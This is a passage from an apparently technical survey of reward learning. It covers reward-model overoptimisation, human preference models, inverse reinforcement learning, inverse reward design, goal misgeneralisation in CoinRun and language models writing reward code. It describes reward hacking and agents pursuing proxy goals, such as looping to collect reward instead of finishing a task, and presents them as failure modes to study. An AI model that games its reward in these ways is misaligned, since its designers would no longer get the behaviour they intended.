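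*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model tends to write. If a good answer scores 0.501 and a bad one 0.500, each training step barely changes the language model. Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the ranking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy on RewardBench2, a common test, correlated negatively with how much they improved the language models trained on them.

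### How much optimisation the data can support

More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimise, but with sharply diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but they found no simple formula for how much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

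√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by 2.3, which justifies choosing from about ten times as many answers.

To test this, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained smaller models on its labels. The highest gain closely followed the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model when the labels contained errors, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why the policy can get worse, because an ideal reward model would predict the average reward when it has no information about an answer,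 and so would never make the policy worse.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence between the language model and its original version, which keeps the two close. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made the model stop moving away from the original earlier, so ending training sooner would have worked as well, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

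Collecting fresh comparisons helps more, as it did in Pong. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log *k* to the final gold reward, so going from one round to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later experiments in which retraining also slowed overoptimisation, but by less each time.

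The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods show the same rise and fall, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits them well. The language model still learns from a limited set of comparisons and can still go wrong on answers unlike any of them.

### What people look for in a clip

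The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They describe a car that is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, so that clip has the lower sum, but most people would presumably prefer it.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much return the agent gave up by not taking the best action at each step. If actions have certain results, regret equals

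V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the best return still available from a state. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and is 5 steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. With regret in place of the sums, the formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the robot that is heading for its goal.

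To find out which model describes people better, the team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants learned a delivery game on a grid, including what every coin, roadblock and collision was worth, and then compared pairs of short routes. After removing those who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

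| Model of the person | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. The game may have been a hard test for regret, since the researchers designed it so that the best move was difficult to find. People who don't know the best move can't judge how far a clip falls short of it.

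The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With roughly 90 preferences or fewer, assuming regret led to a near-optimal policy more often than assuming summed reward, while with about 180 or more, both always led to one. The summed-reward model had an advantage in this comparison, because the team had collected a second batch of preferences purely to help it. Without that batch, the model produced policies worse than random driving. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies. The earlier examples show that this isn't true of comparisons based on summed reward.

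Regret is harder to use because the software must compute the best possible behaviour under every candidate reward function. The team approximated this with successor features. *SP3O* (2026) tries a compromise between the two models that partly accounts for the future without assuming that people know the best action. It also trains the policy without a reward model.

People's judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same delivery game and showed some people each clip's summed reward, others its regret, and a control group neither. Nobody told participants to use the number, but their choices moved towards the measure they saw, and the software learned better rewards when those choices matched the preference model it assumed. A real project couldn't display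 these numbers, since calculating them requires the true reward.

The team therefore tried teaching ten people to judge by regret and another ten to judge by summed reward, and both groups learned to do so. Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in summed reward led to comparatively poor ones, possibly because more consistent answers contain less information about how large the differences are. In an unfamiliar game, the summed-reward group kept applying its measure, but the regret group did not. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant only in some settings.

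*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if people judge by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged by summed reward, the model learns how far each action falls short of the best one, rather than a reward. An agent that uses these scores as rewards can still behave well, because the best actions score 0 and all others score less. But if the scores are all slightly too high, the best actions get a small positive reward at every step, and an agent whose task ends at the goal can collect more reward by never reaching it.

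The distinction hardly matters for most chatbots, because people compare whole answers and each answer counts as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more as developers train language models on longer series of decisions. Someone judging part of an agent's work will then have to decide how much weight to give to what would have happened next, as with the car and the wall.

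## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and from the designer's draft

A person can also do the task themselves instead of comparing clips, and software can work out which reward would explain what they did. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem in 1964, before it had this name, according to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023).

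A robot that has learned a person's reward from demonstrations can plan a new route when someone moves a desk, while one that only copies the person's moves has little guidance. This advantage depends on recovering the right reward, and many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a person steers the office robot to the desk along the clear 12-step route, avoiding the plants. With a reward of 10 for delivery and a discount factor of 0.95, any plant penalty above 1.51 makes that route optimal, so the demonstration fits penalties of 2 and 2,000 equally well. It also fits a reward of zero everywhere, since every route is then optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out this problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on IRL.

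Potential shaping causes a less obvious ambiguity. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the optimal policy, so someone who always acts optimally behaves the same way with or without it. For example, if γ is 0.95 and the potential Φ is 10 while the robot carries coffee and 0 otherwise, the original reward of 10 for delivery and nothing else becomes 9.5 for picking up the coffee, −0.5 for every step of carrying it, and 0 for delivering it. The best route stays the same, although it would be hard to guess from the new reward that the designer wanted coffee on the desk.

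### The maximum-entropy answer

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among the candidates. Their method describes each route by its features, such as the number of steps and trampled plants. It then finds a probability distribution over routes under which the average features match those of the demonstrations. Usually many distributions match, and the method uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because choosing any other would mean assuming something the demonstrations don't show.

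Write P(τ) for the probability of route τ and f(τ) for its list of features. The task is to maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) while keeping Σ P(τ) f(τ) equal to the demonstrated average. Giving each feature a multiplier θ and setting the derivative to zero yields log P(τ) = θ · f(τ) + constant, or

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers serve as the reward weights. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7. For two routes, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use for comparisons.

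Suppose people steer the robot along the clear route 90% of the time and over the plant 10% of the time. Let each step cost c and each plant p, without discounting. The clear route has a reward of −12c and the short one −8c − p, so the odds of 9 to 1 give

p − 4c = log 9 ≈ 2.2.

If the reward were zero everywhere, people would split evenly between the routes, so these demonstrations rule that out. But they fit many pairs of penalties, such as 0.1 for a step and 2.6 for a plant, or 1 for a step and 6.2 for a plant. To work out both penalties, the software needs another choice, for example between two plant-free routes of 8 and 10 steps. If people take the shorter one 73% of the time, the two extra steps have a total penalty of about 1, which makes the penalty about 0.5 for a step and 4.2 for a plant. The software can then predict that if the clear route grew to 16 steps, the difference in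 reward would shrink to 4.2 − 4, or 0.2, and only 55% of people would still go round the plant.

The maximum-entropy method can only use the features and states it is given. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on the office grid with demonstrations of five tasks. It learned to reach a location while avoiding obstacles, but failed to learn to deliver coffee, mail or both, or to patrol four places in order. In those four tasks, the robot's position alone doesn't determine the right move. Saqur and colleagues then used software to learn a finite-state machine from the demonstrations, and the method learned all five tasks when they ran it on the robot's position and the machine's state together.

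### Choosing routes for Google Maps

Google has used IRL to recommend routes. Drivers care about travel time, but also about things such as tolls, road surfaces and how direct a route is, and nobody has a reliable list of weights for these factors. The demonstrations in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* were anonymized trips that people had made with the app's navigation switched on. The road network had about 200 million states, one per road segment. The training set contained 110 million trips, and the reward model had 360 million parameters.

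At this scale, computing time is the difficulty, because most IRL methods must solve a planning problem every time they adjust the reward. Google's researchers split the world into regions, merged road segments that offer no choice of turn, and shortened the planning. Their method considers every possible route only for the next few segments, then assumes that the driver takes the single best route from there, whereas the maximum-entropy method considers every possible route to the destination. Looking ahead 10 segments gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the full maximum-entropy method.

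The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the whole trip exactly.

| Test | Hand-tuned baseline | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Mopeds and scooters, nine metropolitan areas | 44.8% | 55.6% |

These are relative gains of 15.9% and 24.1%. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) also reports benefits to users in live experiments, but gives no figures for them.

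Most of the improvement seems to come from local detail rather than general preferences. In the nine metropolitan areas, the baseline matched 42.7% of car trips. A learned reward that was a weighted sum of general road features matched 45.5%, and one with a separate adjustable value for every road segment matched 49.3%. In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate. The gate is almost never closed and drivers kept using the road, so the software raised the road's reward. This correction is useful, but it doesn't carry over to other gated roads.

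The match rate also measures agreement with what people did, which may differ from what they would have preferred. Since they had navigation switched on, some were presumably just following the app. The paper acknowledges that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want.

### What each kind of data can settle

Even unlimited data leaves some questions about the reward unanswered. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies these questions for several kinds of data, assuming a fixed environment and people whose behaviour exactly matches the software's model of them.

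| Unlimited data | What remains open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | anything that leaves the best actions unchanged | yes |
| Behaviour with random mistakes, where worse actions are less likely | potential shaping, and how reward is divided among chance outcomes | yes |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with random mistakes | only the reward for impossible steps | yes |
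| Comparisons of clips without mistakes | how much better one clip is than another | not if results depend on chance |

The first row assumes that people with several equally good actions take each of them at some point. This rules out the all-zero reward, under which every action is equally good and people would take them all. The third row is more favourable than what developers usually have, because it requires people to compare clips of different lengths, down to single steps, and to judge each pair many times.

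If the robot will work in the environment where the demonstrations took place, the remaining ambiguity about the reward is mostly harmless, even if the robot starts from a different position, because all the remaining rewards lead to the same best behaviour. Potential shaping alone is harmless even if the environment changes, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Ambiguity about how reward is divided among chance outcomes is more dangerous. Suppose a robot passing through a narrow corridor hits a plant 10% of the time. The person's true reward is 0 for a clean pass and −2 for a collision, or −0.2 on average. A reward of −1 for a clean pass and +7 for a collision has the same average, so it explains the person's choices equally well. Then someone moves the plant, and the robot starts hitting it half the time. A trip through the corridor is now worth −1 under the true reward but 3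 under the other, so a robot maximizing the other reward has a reason to go back and forth.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Wherever the effects of actions differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give those actions any value. A real algorithm would probably avoid a reward as odd as +7 for a collision, because most algorithms are biased toward simple rewards. But then the robot's behaviour depends on that bias, which the demonstrations do not support. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments, since a reward that explains people's choices in two buildings has to satisfy two sets of constraints. Google's trips are a mild example, because each destination changes the planning problem slightly.

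### When people don't behave as the software assumes

Every IRL method needs a model of how people turn their preferences into actions, and every such model is wrong to some degree. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines the three most common models. The optimality model assumes that people always take an optimal action. The Boltzmann model assumes that they take action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the best return available after that action and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The maximum causal entropy model extends Ziebart's approach to environments with random transitions.

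The optimality model makes no allowance for mistakes. If one person in ten steers over the plant, the model implies that both routes are equally good, since people took both. The Boltzmann model is much more robust, yielding the right optimal policies for anyone who takes the best actions more often than any other action in every state, even if their mistakes follow a different pattern from the one it assumes. It fails for people with a consistent bias, such as someone who takes a familiar long route most days although a shorter one would suit them better. The causal-entropy model is more robust than the optimality model but less robust than the Boltzmann model.

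None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of how the environment works. Skalse and Abate required the inferred reward to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, and presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that it might not. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. An error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

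Potential shaping helps to explain why. Suppose a reward includes shaping with a potential of 10,000 in one state. At a discount factor of 0.99, the shaping terms cancel and leave behaviour unchanged. At 0.991, they leave the equivalent of a penalty of 10 (0.001 × 10,000) every time the agent enters that state. Software that assumes 0.99 can't distinguish this reward from one without the shaping, although the two produce different behaviour in someone whose true discount factor is 0.991. Nobody knows a person's discount factor to three decimal places, and published estimates vary widely.

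Skalse and Abate also proved that very different rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour. Someone who slightly prefers coffee to tea might choose coffee 50.1% of the time, while someone who slightly prefers tea might choose coffee 49.9% of the time. Their goals are opposite, but it would take about a million observed choices to tell them apart with confidence.

These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might exclude some of them. For example, a reward built from a few sensible features can't contain an arbitrary potential of 10,000. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward, which is unknown. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that the results on discounting and the environment will apply to most models of behaviour, so a more realistic model of human decisions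 wouldn't necessarily help.

Software also can't simply learn the model of behaviour along with the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a single set of observations isn't enough to separate the two, even with a preference for the simplest overall explanation. Someone who walks round the plants may like plants and act sensibly, or may hate plants and always do the opposite of what they want. Both explanations fit every step they take, and ruling out the second requires an assumption about people that software can't learn from their behaviour.

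One response is to drop the assumption that people act as though nobody were watching. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot. While fetching coffee, they might walk up to a plant and make an obvious detour around it, taking a less efficient route to show that plants matter. The robot has a reason to ask questions and to interpret the person's actions as deliberate communication.

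### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a hand-written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as a definition of it. Designers usually have certain situations in mind and check that the reward works in those. The method therefore assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given draft the more it leads to behaviour they would truly like in the training environment. This assumption seems to fit the experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty, since far more of their rewards worked in an easy layout than in a harder one.

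Let w be the true reward weights and φ the average features of the behaviour that the draft produces in training. Then

P(w | draft) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ) / Z(w),

where P(w) is what the agent believed beforehand, β says how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the drafts the designer could have written.

In the paper's main example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, so her draft doesn't mention lava. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero for every draft. The weight for lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the agent's belief about it doesn't change. The map does contain grass, and the draft kept the robot off it, so weights that favour grass become unlikely.

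Suppose Alice's draft subtracts 1 point for each square of dirt and nothing for lava. At the new site, one route crosses 6 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, and another avoids the lava by crossing 10 squares of dirt. The agent assigns equal probability to −20, 0 and 20 as the true weight for lava.

| True weight for lava | Across the lava | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −46 | −10 |
| 0 (the draft taken literally) | −6 | −10 |
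| 20 | 34 | −10 |
| Average of the three | −6 | −10 |
| Worst of the three | −46 | −10 |

An agent that takes the draft reward literally drives into the lava. An agent that is uncertain about lava but maximises its average score does too, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Uncertainty protects the agent only if it also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agent sample possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst case among them, which here is the detour.

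They tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a detector for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training but disagreed on lava, where one of them reported the target. The draft could reward the reading of either sensor, so a robot that followed it literally might head for the lava. The cautious robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

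The harder versions had no lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and a program fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The examples included no lava, so the fitted reward gave lava an arbitrary value. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava, because many other rewards fitted the examples equally well and some penalised lava heavily. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava squares "target", and the robot could not detect that they were unusual.

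The lava was the only new thing on these maps, and avoiding it was always right. If the two squares in the example above had held gold worth 20 points each, the robot would have had the same information and made the same detour, giving up 44 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't anticipate may be of little use in a place full of new things, and it can't make progress if every route contains one. The experiments also used simple weighted sums as rewards. Programs wrote the drafts instead of people, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistake that the formula assumes.

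Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea, and CHAI (2018), a research centre at Berkeley, reports that Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah presented it at a workshop on goal specification that year. The questions have to cover situations that involve the uncertain parts of the reward. If Alice judges rewards by how the robot behaves on maps without lava, her answers leave the weight for lava as uncertain as before. One question about a picture of lava would remove that uncertainty, but someone or something has to notice that lava is worth asking about.

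### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) wanted their agent to get the coin, and gave it 10 points for doing so and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

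Both "get the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training, so the agent's rewards couldn't be used to tell them apart, just as demonstrations can't be used to tell a plant penalty of 2 from one of 2,000. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation. Unlike reward hacking, it leads to a low score on the reward that the designer wrote. It also differs from incompetence, because an agent that had only memorised button presses would have fallen into the first unfamiliar pit.

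Langosco and colleagues define the problem as low reward combined with behaviour that looks more like pursuing some goal than following a fixed routine. They give a formula only for the behaviour, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that "low reward" still has no formal definition in this work.

It is hard to say exactly which goal such an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had two parts, a policy and a value function. The value function gave high scores near the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the final wall passable, the value function gave its highest scores just before the wall, but the policy took the agent through the wall and kept it going right in all 114 runs that got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so inspecting one would have given a wrong idea of what the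 other had learned.

Similar things happened in three other games. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went for the gem 89% of the time. It isn't obvious that this was wrong, since nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered. In the last game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys.

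### Moving the coin during training

The obvious remedy is to vary whatever the agent might mistake for the goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level still learned to find them throughout it. Progress was slower in the maze. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area around the corner where the cheese could appear, the mouse kept relying on the corner until that area was quite big.

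Varying the coin's position requires someone to think of it first. *CoinRun* (2023) tried to avoid this with an agent that kept learning on unrewarded levels where the coin had moved. The agent learned to go for the coin, but it still needed access to those levels.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a program to search for the revealing levels. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the coin has moved in 1% of the levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop at this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the optimal average return.

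Their alternative uses regret, here the return that the agent gives up over a whole level. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. For the agent that always runs to the end, these are the levels with a moved coin, where its regret can be as high as 1, so they are no longer negligible in training. In the ideal case, an agent whose worst regret is within 0.01 of the minimum will be within 0.01 of the best average return on any mix of levels, including one in which the coin has always moved.

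Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds, with revealing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the supply. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun would not be enough in every environment. In the world where cheese usually lay in the corner, agents trained with any version of the adversary went for the cheese when only 1% of the levels were revealing. The best version, which could also edit levels, succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero.

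That version relied on a separate program that solved each level and calculated the best possible return, which a real project would not have. A realistic adversary has to estimate that return, for example from the agent's highest score so far on the level. In the world of keys and chests, agents seldom did well on the revealing levels by luck, so the estimates were too low and the adversary overlooked those levels. The editing version then did worse than ordinary training. When the supply contained no revealing levels, the method worked only if the editor could create them, so it can't help if the simulator has no way to move the coin.

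As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, the method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare situations that the adversary seeks out. That is easy to guarantee when the goal is a coin. But Alice's draft gives lava a weight of zero, so crossing the lava is the better route and going round it counts as regret. An adversary that found the lava maps would therefore train the robot to drive across.

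## Goals given in words and pictures

Someone who wants a robot to fetch coffee would normally say, "Bring a cup of coffee to the desk without stepping on the plants." A language model can turn this sentence into a reward function written as a program. Alternatively, a model that handles both images and text can judge from images whether what the robot did matches the sentence. Either way, the model has to fill in whatever the sentence leaves out.

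A language model might turn the coffee request into this program:

```python
def reward(robot, desk, plants):
    if robot.position in plants:
        return -1.0
    if robot.position == desk and robot.has_coffee:
        return 10.0
    return 0.0
```

The program includes everything mentioned in the sentence, but with the routes and discount factor of the first example, it still trains the robot to walk over a plant because a penalty of 1 is too small. The word "without" forbids stepping on plants altogether, but the program needs a numerical penalty, and the sentence doesn't contain one. The sentence also doesn't specify whether brushing against a leaf counts, how full the cup should be on arrival, or whether the robot may take a colleague's coffee.

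### Eureka's search for reward code

In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write reward programs and improve them by trial and error. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines variables such as the positions of a robot's fingertips. It then wrote 16 reward programs. Software trained a policy on each program that ran without errors and gave each policy a task score. GPT-4 then received the best program and a summary of how the task score and each term of the reward had changed during training. From these it wrote 16 new versions, for example by changing a weight, rewriting a term or adding one. Each search lasted five rounds, and the team ran five searches per task, or up to 400 training runs per task.

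The summary matters because F measures how well a reward worked but not why. A term that stays constant throughout training, for instance, probably gives the agent nothing to learn from. When the team left the individual terms out of the summary, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. On 24 of them, Eureka's rewards trained policies at least as good as those trained with rewards written by expert researchers, even though the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, after first practising turning it to random positions. When Eureka started its search from a human-written reward, even a poor one, the resulting reward was better than both the human's and the one Eureka found unaided. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers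 know which variables matter but are less good at combining them, which is consistent with experts' struggle to choose four numbers for Hungry Thirsty.

Eureka's search depends entirely on F, which someone had already written. For 20 of the tasks, F was a yes-or-no test of success, and for the other nine it was a formula that came with the benchmark. Designers use reward both to define the task and to supply "bread crumbs". Eureka automates the bread crumbs and leaves the definition of the task to F. If F for the office robot checks only that coffee has reached the desk, both routes pass, and nothing in F favors a plant penalty of 2 over a penalty of 1.

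Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and that for many tasks nobody has written one. In one experiment, a person gave GPT-4 written comments on how a humanoid robot was running. The resulting gait was slower than the one from Eureka's best automatic reward, but most of 20 outsiders preferred it.

### A model that watches the trained robot

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces F with a model that evaluates videos. GPT-5 splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs. After each program is used to train a policy, GPT-5 scores video of the policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains the scores. The method keeps the program with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses its explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

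In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. With a policy trained on Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target. With an early policy from the Reward Design Agent, it leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 detected that the hands barely touched the package, and rewrote the reward for moving it forward so that the humanoid earned that reward only when both hands were touching it.

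| Tasks | Source of the reward | Match with the instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 87% |
| | Benchmark designers | 0.68 | 74% |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 42% |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| | Benchmark designers | 0.25 | 8% |

GPT-4.1 scored videos on how well they matched the instruction. The Reward Design Agent also selects rewards using GPT-5's assessments of videos, so some of its lead may come from errors that the two OpenAI models share. But a thrown package is easy to tell from a pushed one, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

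Other instructions concern the order of subtasks. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, had GPT-4o write two reward functions. One scores the agent's choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous one, while the other scores how the agent carries out the current subtask. In a simulated kitchen, for example, a robot had to carry apples and eggs to the sink, alternate between them, and keep away from a stool when handling an egg.

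As with the plant that needs exactly one watering, an ordinary reward can't express the alternation unless the state records the last delivery. When GPT-4o had to write such a reward anyway, it often invented variables or guessed the last delivery from the robot's location. A reward machine, which a language model can also write, would solve the problem too.

The table counts only rewards that let the agent finish its task, and gives the share of them that produced perfectly ordered behaviour.

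| Instruction | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 88% |
| Deliver all supplies of one type before the next | 13% | 77% |
| Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 93% |

The chopping result is the most informative, because a single reward could have expressed that order. Such a reward had to check the coordinates of each ingredient, and only one of GPT-4o's programs did this correctly. Splitting the reward therefore made it easier to write as well as more expressive. Thirty people who watched videos from two of the three settings also rated the two-level agents as much better at following the required order. But a designer must first divide the job into subtasks and write a reward for completing each one.

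### Leaving the weights to comparisons

In all these systems, the language model chooses both the terms and their weights. Two methods from August and September 2026 instead set the weights from people's comparisons.

The framework by Shi and Knox starts with why each objective matters. Someone planning a car's route might list avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks, then realise that both are ways to save time. Each basic objective then needs a measurable substitute, such as trip duration, or peak acceleration as a sign of collisions. These substitutes can mislead, since a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian also has a high peak acceleration. If one measurement causes another, the framework can often drop the second, and an algorithm finds the least burdensome set that still covers every objective.

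The weights come from "would you rather" questions about made-up trips. Suppose a passenger values a minute at between nothing and £1. Asking whether they would pay £5 to save ten minutes shows which half of that range contains their value, and seven such questions narrow the range to less than a penny. With more objectives, each question still cuts the remaining set of possible weights roughly in half.

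*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, which automates a similar process for settings such as medicine, where trial runs are expensive or dangerous. Two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, follow a scripted conversation. They list objectives, discard any that the agent's observations can't measure, and write a short program to measure each of the rest. They also guess the range of values each measurement could take over a whole run.

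Software then makes up outcomes by picking random values from those ranges. For a pandemic, one outcome might have few critically ill people under a long lockdown, and another might have more critically ill people under looser rules. Each question presents two outcomes that differ in at most two respects, chosen because different weights that fit the earlier answers would rank them differently. Some outcomes could never happen, but the answers still help narrow down the possible weights.

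The tests covered lockdown rules, insulin doses for a diabetes patient, and self-driving vehicles in highway traffic, all in simulators. Each task had two hidden "true" rewards for the method to recover. One of the lockdown rewards was

r = −10C − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|change in s|,

where C is the share of the population that is critically ill and s is the strictness of the rules, from 0 to 4. Having 1% of the population critically ill costs 0.1 per step, as much as the strictest lockdown. The description that the team considered realistic for a person to write says only that public health is "the priority, but not at any cost".

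In EARS, Gemini 3 used the description to answer the comparison questions. In the baseline, Gemini 3 wrote a reward program directly from the same description. The team scored the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, where 1 is a perfect match.

EARS did much better than direct prompting on the insulin reward that puts health first, scoring 0.85 against 0.27. If there were no ties, EARS ranked about 92% of pairs correctly and direct prompting about 64%. The differences were smaller where direct prompting already worked. EARS scored 0.89 against 0.79 on an insulin reward based on cost and the risk of death, 0.74 against 0.68 on the lockdown reward above, and 0.95 against 0.94 on the average speed of traffic. It did worse than direct prompting on a traffic reward that combines speed with safe distances.

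Even with a better description, which a language model wrote from the hidden reward's code and which included the trade-offs, direct prompting still scored only 0.21 on the health-first insulin reward. EARS scored 0.84 on that reward but only 0.20 on the difficult traffic reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested EARS with a simulated person who answered according to the true reward. They fitted the simulated person to the same trajectories they used for scoring, so those results are probably too optimistic. No real people answered questions in any of the experiments, and nobody trained a policy on the finished rewards, so it isn't known how well an agent optimising them would behave.

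### Success as a match between picture and sentence

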